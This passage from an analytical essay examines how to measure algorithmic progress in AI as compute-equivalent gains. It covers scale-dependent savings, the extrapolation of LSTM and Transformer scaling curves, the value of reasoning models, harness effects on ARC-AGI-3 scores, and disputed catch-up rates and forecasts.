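Sparse attention, in which each token looks at only some of the earlier ones, nearly doubled the compute needed in the small model and made little difference in the larger one. This fits the idea of an advantage that grows with scale, but neither compute-dependent change saved any compute. The table is also inconsistent. It gives sparse attention a saving of 0.96 in the larger model, but sparse attention finished with a lower loss than the baseline there (3.418 against 3.542), so by the researchers' definition the saving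 should be at least 1.

By contrast, the combined saving from the compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the benefit of anything that speeds up the start of training may look larger than it is in models that have barely begun to learn. Still, in the plain sense of the term, these savings were as scale-dependent as the others.

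The benefit of data filtering may also fade with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, reports that filtering helps with small compute budgets but becomes harmful with enough compute, when a model does best on unfiltered text. This would be another reason to doubt that the data gains in the 2026 grid experiment carry over to the frontier.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably becomes more valuable with scale. A model has to solve some of the problems before training can reward its successes, and small models may solve almost none. Forethought considers this likely but found no study that measures how much compute the method saves at different scales.

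### One series of models, two growth rates

When a new method's saving depends on scale, how fast the saving grows over time depends on the algorithm it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in training compute, which increases every year along the historical trend. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but by 0% relative to dense Transformers.

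Both rates describe the same models, and nobody invents a new method during the series. The LSTM falls further behind each year because the training runs get larger. The dense Transformer stays a factor of 2 behind because the researchers assumed a constant gap. If the advantage of mixture-of-experts models also grows with scale, the second rate would be above zero but would still differ from the first.

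When compute grows steadily, a saving that grows with compute is therefore hard to distinguish from one that grows with time. The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate every year. Some of the yearly progress they measured may have come from using the Transformer in ever larger runs.

Scale-dependent algorithms can't fully explain recent progress. Epoch AI's newsletter points out that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and better data is a more natural explanation for that. A growing advantage over LSTMs also seems unlikely to affect catch-up rates measured since 2023, because those rates compare Transformers with other Transformers.

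### How far the LSTM curve has to stretch

The 352-fold saving relies on a very long extrapolation. The largest LSTM in the experiment used about 10^17 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. To match the Transformer of 2023, an LSTM would need 352 × 1.3 × 10^22, or about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than seven orders of magnitude beyond that. The 29-fold saving also seems to rely on a short extrapolation, since the LSTM reaches that loss at about 8 × 10^17 FLOP on the fitted curve.

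Small errors in the exponents produce large errors in the estimated gain over such a wide range of compute. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The estimated total gain, originally 3,360, then ranged from 485 to 35,860. Changing the assumed minimum loss had much less effect. In all these variations, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for most of the total, so their large share is better supported than the size of the total gain.

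The statistical errors on the exponents are only about 0.001, far smaller than a 25% change in the gap. The greater risk is that the LSTMs were not as good as they could have been. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings at each size might narrow the gap or even change the exponent. They did try adding a second layer, which made the LSTM worse.

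The LSTM learned from stretches of only 32 tokens, while the Transformer learned from passages of 128, which could have put the LSTM at a growing disadvantage. The shorter stretches followed good practice from 2017, but they limit how well an LSTM can learn connections between distant words, which probably matter more as the loss falls. Longer stretches might have given the LSTM a steeper curve. However, modern Transformers train on passages of many thousands of tokens, where an LSTM's fixed-size memory would be a greater handicap than it was here.

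The experiment also used an LSTM design from before the Transformer and excluded later variants such as xLSTM. That is right for estimating how much compute developers in 2017 would have needed with the methods they had. It is less suitable for estimating the compute needed if Transformers had never appeared, because some of the effort that went into Transformers would have gone into improving LSTMs instead.

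### One invention at two thresholds

Suppose that a capability first appeared in the 2023-scale Transformer from the table, trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If the extrapolation is right, the Transformer's capability gain over LSTMs is 352. At a loss of 5.3, which the small models in the experiment can reach, using a Transformer instead of an LSTM reduces the compute needed by only a factor of 8. A researcher who kept measuring at that loss would still find a factor of 8, however large the biggest training runs became.

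The growth from 8 to 352 required more compute but no further invention. On the fitted curves, a tenfold increase in a modern Transformer's compute has the same effect as a 24-fold increase in an LSTM's. Estimates of effective compute count the extra factor of 2.4 as algorithmic progress, although developers obtained it only by paying for a larger run. If training budgets had stayed fixed, they would have gotten only the saving at the old scale.

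Such a method is also easy to overlook, because researchers usually try new ideas on small models. A team that tested sparse attention only at 50 million parameters would have rejected it. Teams can also make the opposite mistake. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A small experiment can therefore predict a large capability gain only if it covers enough model sizes to show the slope, and if the slope stays the same at much larger sizes.

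These savings are all measured at equal loss, but an LSTM and a Transformer with the same average loss could make different mistakes. If the LSTM were worse at using information from the beginning of a long document, it would need even more compute to match the Transformer on tasks that need that information, and perhaps no amount would be enough.

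## When does a new capability resist being counted as saved compute?

A compute-equivalent gain is undefined when the old method could not have reached the new capability with any amount of compute. For other advances, the gain can be calculated but omits much of what changed, such as the compute needed to run the model or the kind of task it can do. Most of these problems arise with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

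### An old method with a higher floor

Suppose that two methods have scaling laws that differ only in the loss they can never get below:

$$L_{\text{old}} = 2.0 + 100\,C^{-0.1} \qquad L_{\text{new}} = 1.8 + 100\,C^{-0.1}$$

With equal compute, the new method's loss is always 0.2 lower. But the compute it saves depends enormously on the threshold:

| Loss threshold | Old method needs (FLOP) | New method needs (FLOP) | Saving |
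|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 10^20 | 1.6 × 10^19 | 6x |
| 2.5 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^21 | 29x |
| 2.2 | 9.8 × 10^26 | 9.5 × 10^23 | 1,024x |
| 2.1 | 10^30 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 59,000x |
| 2.0 | no finite amount | 9.8 × 10^26 | undefined |

This differs from a steeper curve, where the saving keeps growing with scale but stays finite. It is also hard to detect in advance. If the old method's floor were 1.95 instead of 2.0, the saving at a loss of 2.0 would be a factor of about a million. A researcher who only had enough compute to reach losses above 3 would struggle to tell the two floors apart, since slightly different values for the other constants would fit the same points.

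Extra compute can also do little for a method on one test but improve it steadily on another. Minerva is a version of Google's language model PaLM with extra training on scientific papers. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to PaLM's scores against the logarithm of compute. They used it to estimate how many times more compute PaLM would need to match Minerva when Minerva answers each question many times and submits the most common answer. The estimate was 1.2 million times on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 6 times on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates were implausibly high. A direct comparison on MATH gives a safer lower limit, since the extra training alone helped more than making PaLM 67 times larger. They also note that a huge multiplier may only mean that extra compute does little for the old model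 on that test.

For many agents, they gave no multiplier at all. An agent in this sense is a language model inside a program that lets it run code, browse the web or keep notes. One such agent planned and carried out chemical syntheses with laboratory equipment, which a bare language model can't do at any size. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing agents with other agents instead, but the data for this are thin. On a question-answering test, an agent called LATS scored 71 and an earlier one scored 32. They converted this 39-point difference using the 15-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they assumed differed tenfold in compute:

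$$10^{39/15} \approx 400$$

If the gap had been 20 points, the estimate would have been 90 instead of 400. The 400 is little better than a guess because the slope is based on only two models.

### Advances that make larger runs possible

Some improvements make a training run possible without reducing the number of operations. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes gives the example of long passages of text. The original Transformer can process a passage of any length in principle, but its memory use grows until the chips spend nearly all their time waiting for data. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, reduced memory use but also worsened performance somewhat. Later variants recovered most of the lost performance and still used little memory.

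At equal passage length, multi-query attention looks like a step backwards, as it did in Sanderson and colleagues' small models. On very long passages, training with the older method would still take a finite number of operations, but it might take decades. A ratio of training times would therefore show an enormous advantage for multi-query attention that a ratio of operations misses. Byrnes considers such methods very important but couldn't find a way to quantify them.

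Work on parallel training causes a different problem, because its gains can be counted twice. Byrnes imagines a company whose chips run at 60% of their peak speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the rate drops to 40%. Engineers then bring it back up to 60%. Their work makes the enlarged cluster 1.5 times as productive, but the number of operations in the training run already includes that improvement. Multiplying the growth in compute by another 1.5 for better algorithms would count it again. These gains are also limited, because no chip can exceed its peak speed.

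The same applies to techniques that keep large training runs stable. If the old method fails above a certain size, its scaling curve ends there. A researcher can still extrapolate the curve, but the resulting compute estimate is for a run that would have failed.

### Models with a different purpose

A plain language model learns to continue text. If a user types a question, the model may continue with another question, and a larger model may only produce a more convincing one. InstructGPT's developers trained it to answer. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this training was worth more than 3,900 times the compute, a figure that multiplies the gains from two steps. Training on examples written by people improved raters' opinions of the answers more than a 30-fold increase in model size did. Reinforcement learning from human ratings then improved those opinions more than a further 130-fold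 increase would have.

The models in that comparison ranged from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, so the largest factor measurable at either step was about 130. Davidson and colleagues also call the measure overly optimistic, because the reinforcement learning had directly optimised for human preferences. The same model can defensibly be given a multiplier of 3,900 or, on many standard language tests, a multiplier of 1, but neither describes its overall improvement.

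The ability to process images is a more extreme case. A text-only model cannot take in a photograph, however much compute its developers use. They could add a program that describes pictures in words, but they would then be comparing the new model with a different system.

### Paying when the model runs

Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques that developers apply after the main training run, mostly from 2020 to 2023. Many of the individual gains were between about 5 and 30. Some of the techniques save training compute by using far more compute for each answer:

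| Technique | How it works | Gain in training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Model learns to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20x | 1x |
| Orca | Small model learns from a larger model's explanations | about 10x | 1x |
| AlphaCode selection | Program chooses among many candidate solutions | about 6x | under 2x |
| Chain of thought | Prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning | over 9x | 10x |
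| LATS | Agent searches through possible actions | over 10x | about 80x |
| Verification | Second model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26x | 200x |

These estimated gains apply to particular benchmarks, and some are probably too high. Google had trained its largest PaLM model on too little data for its size, which made extra compute look less useful and chain of thought look more valuable. With newer models, Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from chain of thought.

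If a model gives *n* answers and each takes *c* operations, the total compute is

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{training}} + n\,c$$

In the verification experiment, a model with 6 billion parameters outperformed one with 175 billion on school mathematics problems. The larger model had used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP more in training. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so a 200-token answer from the large model takes about 7 × 10^13 FLOP. Generating and checking 100 answers with the small models takes about 4.8 × 10^14. That is an extra 4 × 10^14 FLOP per question, which cancels the training savings after roughly 700 million questions. A researcher who needs a few thousand answers keeps almost all of the savings, but a company with a popular chatbot might not.

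### How much compute is a reasoning model worth?

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in late 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg (August 2025), estimated how much training compute this method had saved.

Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and training compute of OpenAI's earlier GPT models. They used the curve to estimate how much compute those models would have needed to match o1's score, then divided that by the training compute of GPT-4o, the non-reasoning model that o1 was probably built on. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about 9x. They repeated this for two sets of competition mathematics problems and several other reasoning models, including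 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, and they settled on about 10x.

One bias probably makes this estimate too low. Later GPT models had better training methods as well as more compute, and the fitted curve attributes the gains from both to compute, which overstates how much extra compute helped. On the other hand, the models may have seen some of the test questions in training, and Ho and Berg had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from.

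Longer answers account for much of the gain. For Claude, about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale came from reasoning training and half from more time to think, so each was worth roughly a factor of 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many tokens. Under Chinchilla's rule, an ordinary model with ten times the training compute would have about 3.2 times as many parameters and use about 3.2 times as much compute per token. The reasoning model would then use six to nineteen times as much compute per answer as the larger model it matched.

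Reasoning training used little compute at first. Ho and Berg thought it had probably added less than 20% to the training compute of these models, which would reduce a tenfold gain to 8.3 at worst. That share may grow, since Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* noted that if reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with total training compute within perhaps a year. If it used as much compute as the initial training, the same tenfold gain would be only fivefold. But a developer can do more post-training and still use less compute overall by starting from a smaller model. OpenAI did this with GPT-5, whose final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

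The gain also varies by task. Ho and Berg found that reasoning models did essentially no better than ordinary ones on about 10% of the benchmarks they checked. They also found little benefit in creative writing or in guessing where a photograph was taken. On most other benchmarks, scores rose by more than five percentage points. Mathematics and programming probably benefit most because a computer can check the answers, which makes training easier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in those two fields. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test that allows five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

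### Same loss, different capability

Figures that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published in December 2026 show how much depends on the choice of threshold. Kaplan was arguing against a proposal from OpenAI to use pre-training loss, the loss after the initial training on text, as an industry speed limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of loss with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index:

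| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, so the compute gain from reasoning is 1 at a loss threshold, meaning no compute is saved. Yet o1 scores higher on the capability index than even GPT-4.5, a much larger model with a lower loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's own loss figures also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. However, the older losses may not be fully comparable with the newer ones, because OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens.

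The table also allows a rough check on Ho and Berg's estimate. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the compute for either GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, but suppose that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much. Then tenfold more compute raised the index by 10 points, and o1's 15.5-point lead over GPT-4o was equivalent to using 10^1.55, or about 35, times the compute. If GPT-4.5 used only five times as much compute, the gain would be 12x, and if it used twenty times as much, about 100x. These gains are somewhat higher than Ho and Berg's central estimate but mostly within their range.

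Byrnes puts reasoning, reinforcement learning from human ratings and image handling in a category of changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". He agrees that they matter, but his main question is whether training efficiency has improved exponentially for years, as the threefold yearly rate from Ho and colleagues suggests. He is right to keep reasoning training out of that rate, because it is based on loss.

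But his category is too broad if it rules out a multiplier for a particular benchmark. Larger GPT models kept doing better on GPQA, so we can reasonably ask how large an ordinary model would have to be to match o1 there. The answer is useful if whoever quotes it states the benchmark and how much the model may write before answering. It shouldn't be used as a general factor in effective compute, because a tenfold gain on science questions would greatly overstate the improvement in creative writing. For very large multipliers, Ho and Berg caution that there may not be enough text to train an ordinary model many orders of magnitude larger than today's, and synthetic text would probably change the scaling curve.

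### Reinforcement learning on small models

Researchers have mostly indirect evidence, from other techniques, that reinforcement learning works poorly below a certain model size. Davidson and colleagues note that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools, that small GPT-3 models gained little from seeing solved examples, and that chain of thought usually helps larger models more.

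Reinforcement learning from human ratings can work even on a weak model. It worked well for the version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters. Raters can say which of two poor answers is better, so even a weak model gets useful feedback. An automatic check of mathematics answers, however, usually gives every wrong answer a zero. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the model will succeed at least once on 81% of problems. If the chance is 0.1%, it will succeed at least once on only 1.6% of problems, and training will have almost nothing to reward.

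If that explanation is right, a team that tried o1's training method on a much smaller model in 2019 might have measured no gain. The method would have needed the later growth in compute to work, so researchers could not cleanly divide credit for the resulting capability between compute and algorithms.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. It scores AI systems on whether they complete the games and how many actions they need compared with people. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That is 125 times the earlier score, but it can't be converted into a compute saving. The earlier models scored so close to zero that their results hardly show how quickly scores would have risen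 with more compute.

The score also depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that this harness had discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action and deleted the oldest messages when the history became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as many tokens. The same training run would therefore pass a 30% threshold only with OpenAI's changes to the harness.

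With a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, Astra scored 99.9%. How long the model reasons also matters, but not in a way that would allow a simple correction for running costs:

| Astra's reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |

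The setting with the most reasoning was the cheapest, perhaps because the model wasted fewer actions. A little reasoning was worse than none.

Training compute for the newest models is still uncertain. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for Astra, but Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that it trained on 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 120 days. If these were recent Nvidia chips, each doing about 10^15 useful operations per second, the run used about 0.8 to 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP, up to twice as much as Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026. The article doesn't give the chips' speed or how much of the time went into the final model, so the true figure could easily be several times lower.

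Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, some much less. If Claude Opus 4.6 was one of these, Astra may have had at least ten times as much training compute. To calculate how much of the improvement came from better algorithms, researchers would still need to know what Opus 4.6's methods would have scored with Astra's compute, and a score of 0.50% gives them almost nothing to extrapolate from.

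## Is progress faster before a capability is first reached, or after?

Testing Hernandez and Brown's idea that efficiency often improves faster before a capability appears than afterwards requires converting each gain into a rate. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *G* over *T* months, the average halving time is

$$H = \frac{T}{\log_2 G}$$

| Gain | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000x | 10 years | 12 months |
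| 1,000x | 3 years | 3.6 months |
| 10^30x | 50 years | 6 months |
| 44x (ImageNet, after AlexNet) | 7 years | about 16 months |
| 10x (Anson Ho's guess for recent language models) | 1 year | 3.6 months |

A 1,000-fold capability gain is faster than the later progress on ImageNet, whether it took three years or ten. It matches a tenfold yearly fall if it took three years, and is much slower if it took ten. Even a 10^30-fold saving over brute force would be slower than a tenfold yearly fall if it were spread over 50 years of research. The brute-force argument therefore shows that the total gain is large, but not that it came quickly.

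The formula also shows how large a capability gain must be for the claim about speed to hold. To beat a 16-month halving time over the three years before 2012, AlexNet had to cut compute only about 4.8-fold compared with the best classifier of 2009, but to beat a tenfold yearly fall over three years, a new method has to cut it more than 1,000-fold. Hernandez and Brown compared their guess with the slow catch-up rate in their own data, and their claim is much easier to believe against that rate than against the faster recent ones.

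### Where to start the clock

The period before a first success has no natural starting point. Suppose that methods for some task don't improve for nine years, then improve 1,000-fold in the tenth. The halving time is 12 months when measured over the decade and 1.2 months when measured over the final year. Starting the count just before the breakthrough is the same mistake as turning the 205 days after Grok 3 into a yearly rate.

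The SAT solver timings that Grace reproduces cover the periods before and after a first success on two problems. The 1994 solver ran out of time on both, and a 1996 solver finished the first at least 458 times faster and the second at least 52 times faster. The time needed therefore halved at least every 2.7 months on the first problem and every 4.2 months on the second. By 2008 it had fallen another 23-fold on the first and 314-fold on the second, halving every 32 months and every 17 months if the gains took all twelve years. Progress was faster before the first success on both problems, although the total gain afterwards may be larger on the second.

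However, those two years are only the gap between two solvers in the comparison. If solvers had made no progress on these problems from 1984 to 1994, the earlier halving times would be at most 16 and 25 months. Progress would still be faster before the first success than after it on the first problem, but perhaps not on the second.

The rate also depends on the loss threshold. In the earlier example of two methods whose losses level off at 2.0 and 1.8, the new method cut the compute needed 6-fold at a loss of 3.0 and 59,000-fold at a loss of 2.1. If researchers took three years to invent it, the same work gives a compute halving time of 14 months at the first threshold and 2.3 months at the second.

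When a capability is first reached, it is often near the limit of what older methods can do. Extra compute improves those methods little at that point, and a better method saves the most compute. A few years later the same capability is easy to reach, and a new method may save much less. Measured progress at a fixed threshold could then slow down after the capability is first reached, even if researchers kept making equally good discoveries.

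### Jumps between architectures

New architectures are the other main reason to expect rapid progress before a first success. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that the move to Transformers made a huge difference and that the correction of Kaplan's rule was the only other big step. He estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 produced less than a 10-fold gain in total, or about 30% a year. He roughly counts 3-fold for mixture-of-experts models, under 1.5-fold for five smaller refinements and 2-fold for everything Gundlach and colleagues left out.

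At Byrnes's rate of 30% a year, developers would need almost 16 years to match the 60-fold saving that Ho and colleagues attributed to the Transformer. But that rate excludes gains from better data, reasoning training and methods for long passages, which he counts separately. Better data and reasoning training have probably contributed much of the recent fall in the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score, so 30% is far too low as an overall catch-up rate.

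Dario Amodei, whom Byrnes quotes, describes a steadier process. He writes that leading companies often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold, and once in a while 10-fold. It takes about 13 of the smallest to equal one of the largest, so which kind matters more depends on how often each occurs, which Amodei doesn't quantify. He thinks progress has probably sped up a lot since 2020, from about 1.7-fold a year to perhaps 4-fold. Byrnes doubts the speedup because there were presumably more easy improvements left to find in 2020.

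Jumps also speed up progress after a first success, because a new architecture usually reduces the compute needed for many older capabilities too. Jumps therefore make progress faster before a first success than after it only if they save more compute at the frontier than below it, as the Transformer seems to have done.

### How much does copying help?

Once one developer has reached a capability, others know it is achievable, and they may be able to copy the first developer's methods or train on its model's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether such advantages could make up for having only a tenth of the leading companies' compute.

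One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the broad outline of the design had built RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close in accuracy, scoring 80.3% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. RoseTTAFold used an estimated 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about half of AlphaFold 2's 3 × 10^21, but Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 was still the more efficient system. The example shows how quickly others can copy a breakthrough, but it isn't an efficiency gain, because RoseTTAFold didn't match AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

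Reasoning models are a better example. Several companies released their own within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek-R1, used 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. That would be a tenfold saving in compute, though the o1 estimate depends on a guess about which model o1 started from. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

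Distillation can save even more compute on a narrow task. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs, one with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on the MATH competition problems, close to R1's 97.3%. It scored 49.1% on the GPQA science questions, well below R1's 71.5%. Epoch AI concludes from this and other patchy evidence that distillation can reduce compute several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold. It thinks a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher is unlikely to match the teacher's breadth.

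A one-off saving of this kind raises a measured yearly rate most when the period is short, and many of the published trend lines cover less than a year. Suppose the compute needed for some capability falls tenfold a year for two years, and copying and distillation account for a single fivefold saving in the first year. Without that saving, the compute needed would fall 2-fold in the first year, or about 4.5-fold a year when averaged over both years.

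A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that distillation saves compute only once, because small models afterwards improve only as fast as the large ones they learn from. Byrnes replied that a better teacher allows a smaller student to reach the same score. If an older teacher can bring a student with 100 billion parameters to some level, a newer one might do it with 40 billion. His reply seems right for a fixed threshold. It also means that part of the measured catch-up would slow down if the best models stopped improving or their owners stopped offering access to them.

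Copying has practical limits too. A company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Followers can also do worse than the original. Another commenter on Byrnes's post compared Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, with two families of open models from 2023, and Gopher reached the same score on a test of everyday reasoning with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes suggested that better data might explain the difference, since Gopher's training dataset contained about 20 times as much text from books.

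The training compute needed to reach a given capability can still fall quickly within one company. Scher compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later. Qwen3 used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on most tests. Part of the improvement came from reasoning at length, which made it more expensive to run despite its smaller size. But the base versions, which had no reasoning training, were also very close in ability, so most of the tenfold saving doesn't depend on longer answers.

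### Did wasteful first runs create the trend?

If the first system to reach a threshold used far more compute than it needed, later systems can reach it with less compute without any new methods. Shah withdrew his claim that such excess compute use by Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 largely explained the results of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, because Scher got similar results without those two models.

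The details support Scher on the main point. Llama 3.1-405B set a compute record at only one of the thresholds, and it wasn't the most influential model there. Three neighbouring thresholds that include neither Llama nor Grok give yearly falls of 17-fold, 26-fold and 16-fold. Shah found those rates plausible, if perhaps slightly high. He still thought the drop in the weighted mean, from 57-fold to 44-fold, was large for removing two models, and that Grok 3 probably caused nearly all of it.

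Independent evidence suggests that xAI and Meta used compute wastefully. Epoch AI says Grok 3 and Grok 4 are probably inefficient for their size. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* notes that Qwen2.5-72B came close to GPT-4o with a sixth as many parameters as Llama 3.1-405B. Training Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens took about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of what Meta had used for Llama about two months earlier. Algorithms can hardly have improved fivefold in two months, which suggests that Meta used more compute than it needed.

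Shah suggested reporting two rates, one for catching up with Grok or Llama and one for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. The two rates have different uses. Avoiding waste does reduce the compute a developer needs, so those savings should count when a government wants to know how soon many developers could afford a dangerous capability, but not when the aim is to measure how quickly algorithms improve.

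Scher and Shah also disagreed about the method. Ho and colleagues had used it only in an appendix and called the results less reliable than their main estimate. Scher objected that their main estimate depends on just twelve Llama models, fewer than the appendix uses. Shah answered that the main problem was not the number of models but that the results changed enormously with choices that shouldn't matter much. When Scher used only the most reliable compute estimates, the yearly fall in compute ranged from 1.15-fold to 19,400-fold across individual thresholds. The median was 13-fold, close to the 16-fold in his main analysis, so the typical rate is much better supported than the rate for any single threshold.

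### The forecast for September 2026

Shah forecast that by 29 September 2026 some model would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on Artificial Analysis's index with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the top of his interval was 10^24. Scher predicted 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% interval from a tenth of that to ten times as much.

The forecasts' date has passed, but nobody can settle them as written because the index changed. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that Artificial Analysis replaced some of the tests in the index and that the best models scored 50 or below on the new scale. A fairer way to judge the forecasts is to check whether any model has since matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with far less compute.

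The best candidate is Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from February 2026, which uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. Epoch AI's model pages, *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* and *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*, give both models a score of 144 on its capability index. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) gives the Qwen model 37 on the company's newer scale. Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp*, a directory page that copies such scores, lists the DeepSeek model at 32.9, but that score may come from a different version of the scale.

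Its training compute is uncertain. *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open weights MoE performers* notes that Alibaba didn't disclose the training data. At six operations per active parameter per token, the possibilities are:

| Training tokens (assumed) | Training compute | Saving over DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
|---|---|---|
| 17 trillion | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 12x |
| 36 trillion | 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 6x |
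| 56 trillion | 10^24 FLOP | 4x |
| 106 trillion | 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 2x |

Alibaba trained the previous generation, Qwen3, on about 36 trillion tokens. If it used between 36 and 56 trillion this time, the result falls inside both intervals but short of both central predictions. The result came seven months before the deadline, so a later model may have needed less compute. This evidence suggests that the compute needed fell several-fold within the year, but the drop was well above 3-fold only if the token count was near the lower end or a later model did better.

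A model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, points out that Qwen 3.8 27B came within a point of two models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. But if it uses all 27 billion parameters for every token, as the 27-billion version of Qwen3.5 does, training it on more than 23 trillion tokens would take more compute than training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did.

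Models with the same overall score can also have different abilities. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.5 27B matched a version of GPT-5 on the overall index but did far worse on a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, scoring −42 against −10. The compute saving would be much smaller if the threshold were based on factual recall.

### Missing failures and missing models

People usually choose a capability to study after some system has reached it, often because the success was dramatic. Problems that remain unsolved after decades of work have no capability gain to measure, so averages exclude the slow progress on them. This makes progress before a first success look faster than it typically is.

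Failed methods are missing for a similar reason. Researchers rarely publish ideas that saved no compute or stopped helping in larger models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sees the same problem in reports of algorithms discovered with AI's help, where a bias towards successes makes the results hard to generalise. A list of published improvements can therefore show what researchers achieved but greatly overstate how often attempts succeed.

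After the first success, missing models can bias the measured rate of progress in either direction. Scher notes that developers seldom build or test very weak models any more, so nobody knows how little compute they would now need to reach a low threshold. This probably makes catch-up look too slow at low thresholds. Trend lines follow only the record-setters, which leaves out models like Gopher's inefficient successors and can make catch-up look too fast.

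Errors in the compute figures have a more systematic effect, because the direct method always picks the lowest figure. If the estimates for ten equally efficient models are typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the lowest will on average be about five times too low. As more models appear, the lowest estimate can keep falling even if methods don't improve. An estimate that is too high matters only if the model was the first to reach its threshold. Scher found that a few faulty estimates had pushed an early version of his result to about 200-fold a year, and he corrected the ones he could check.

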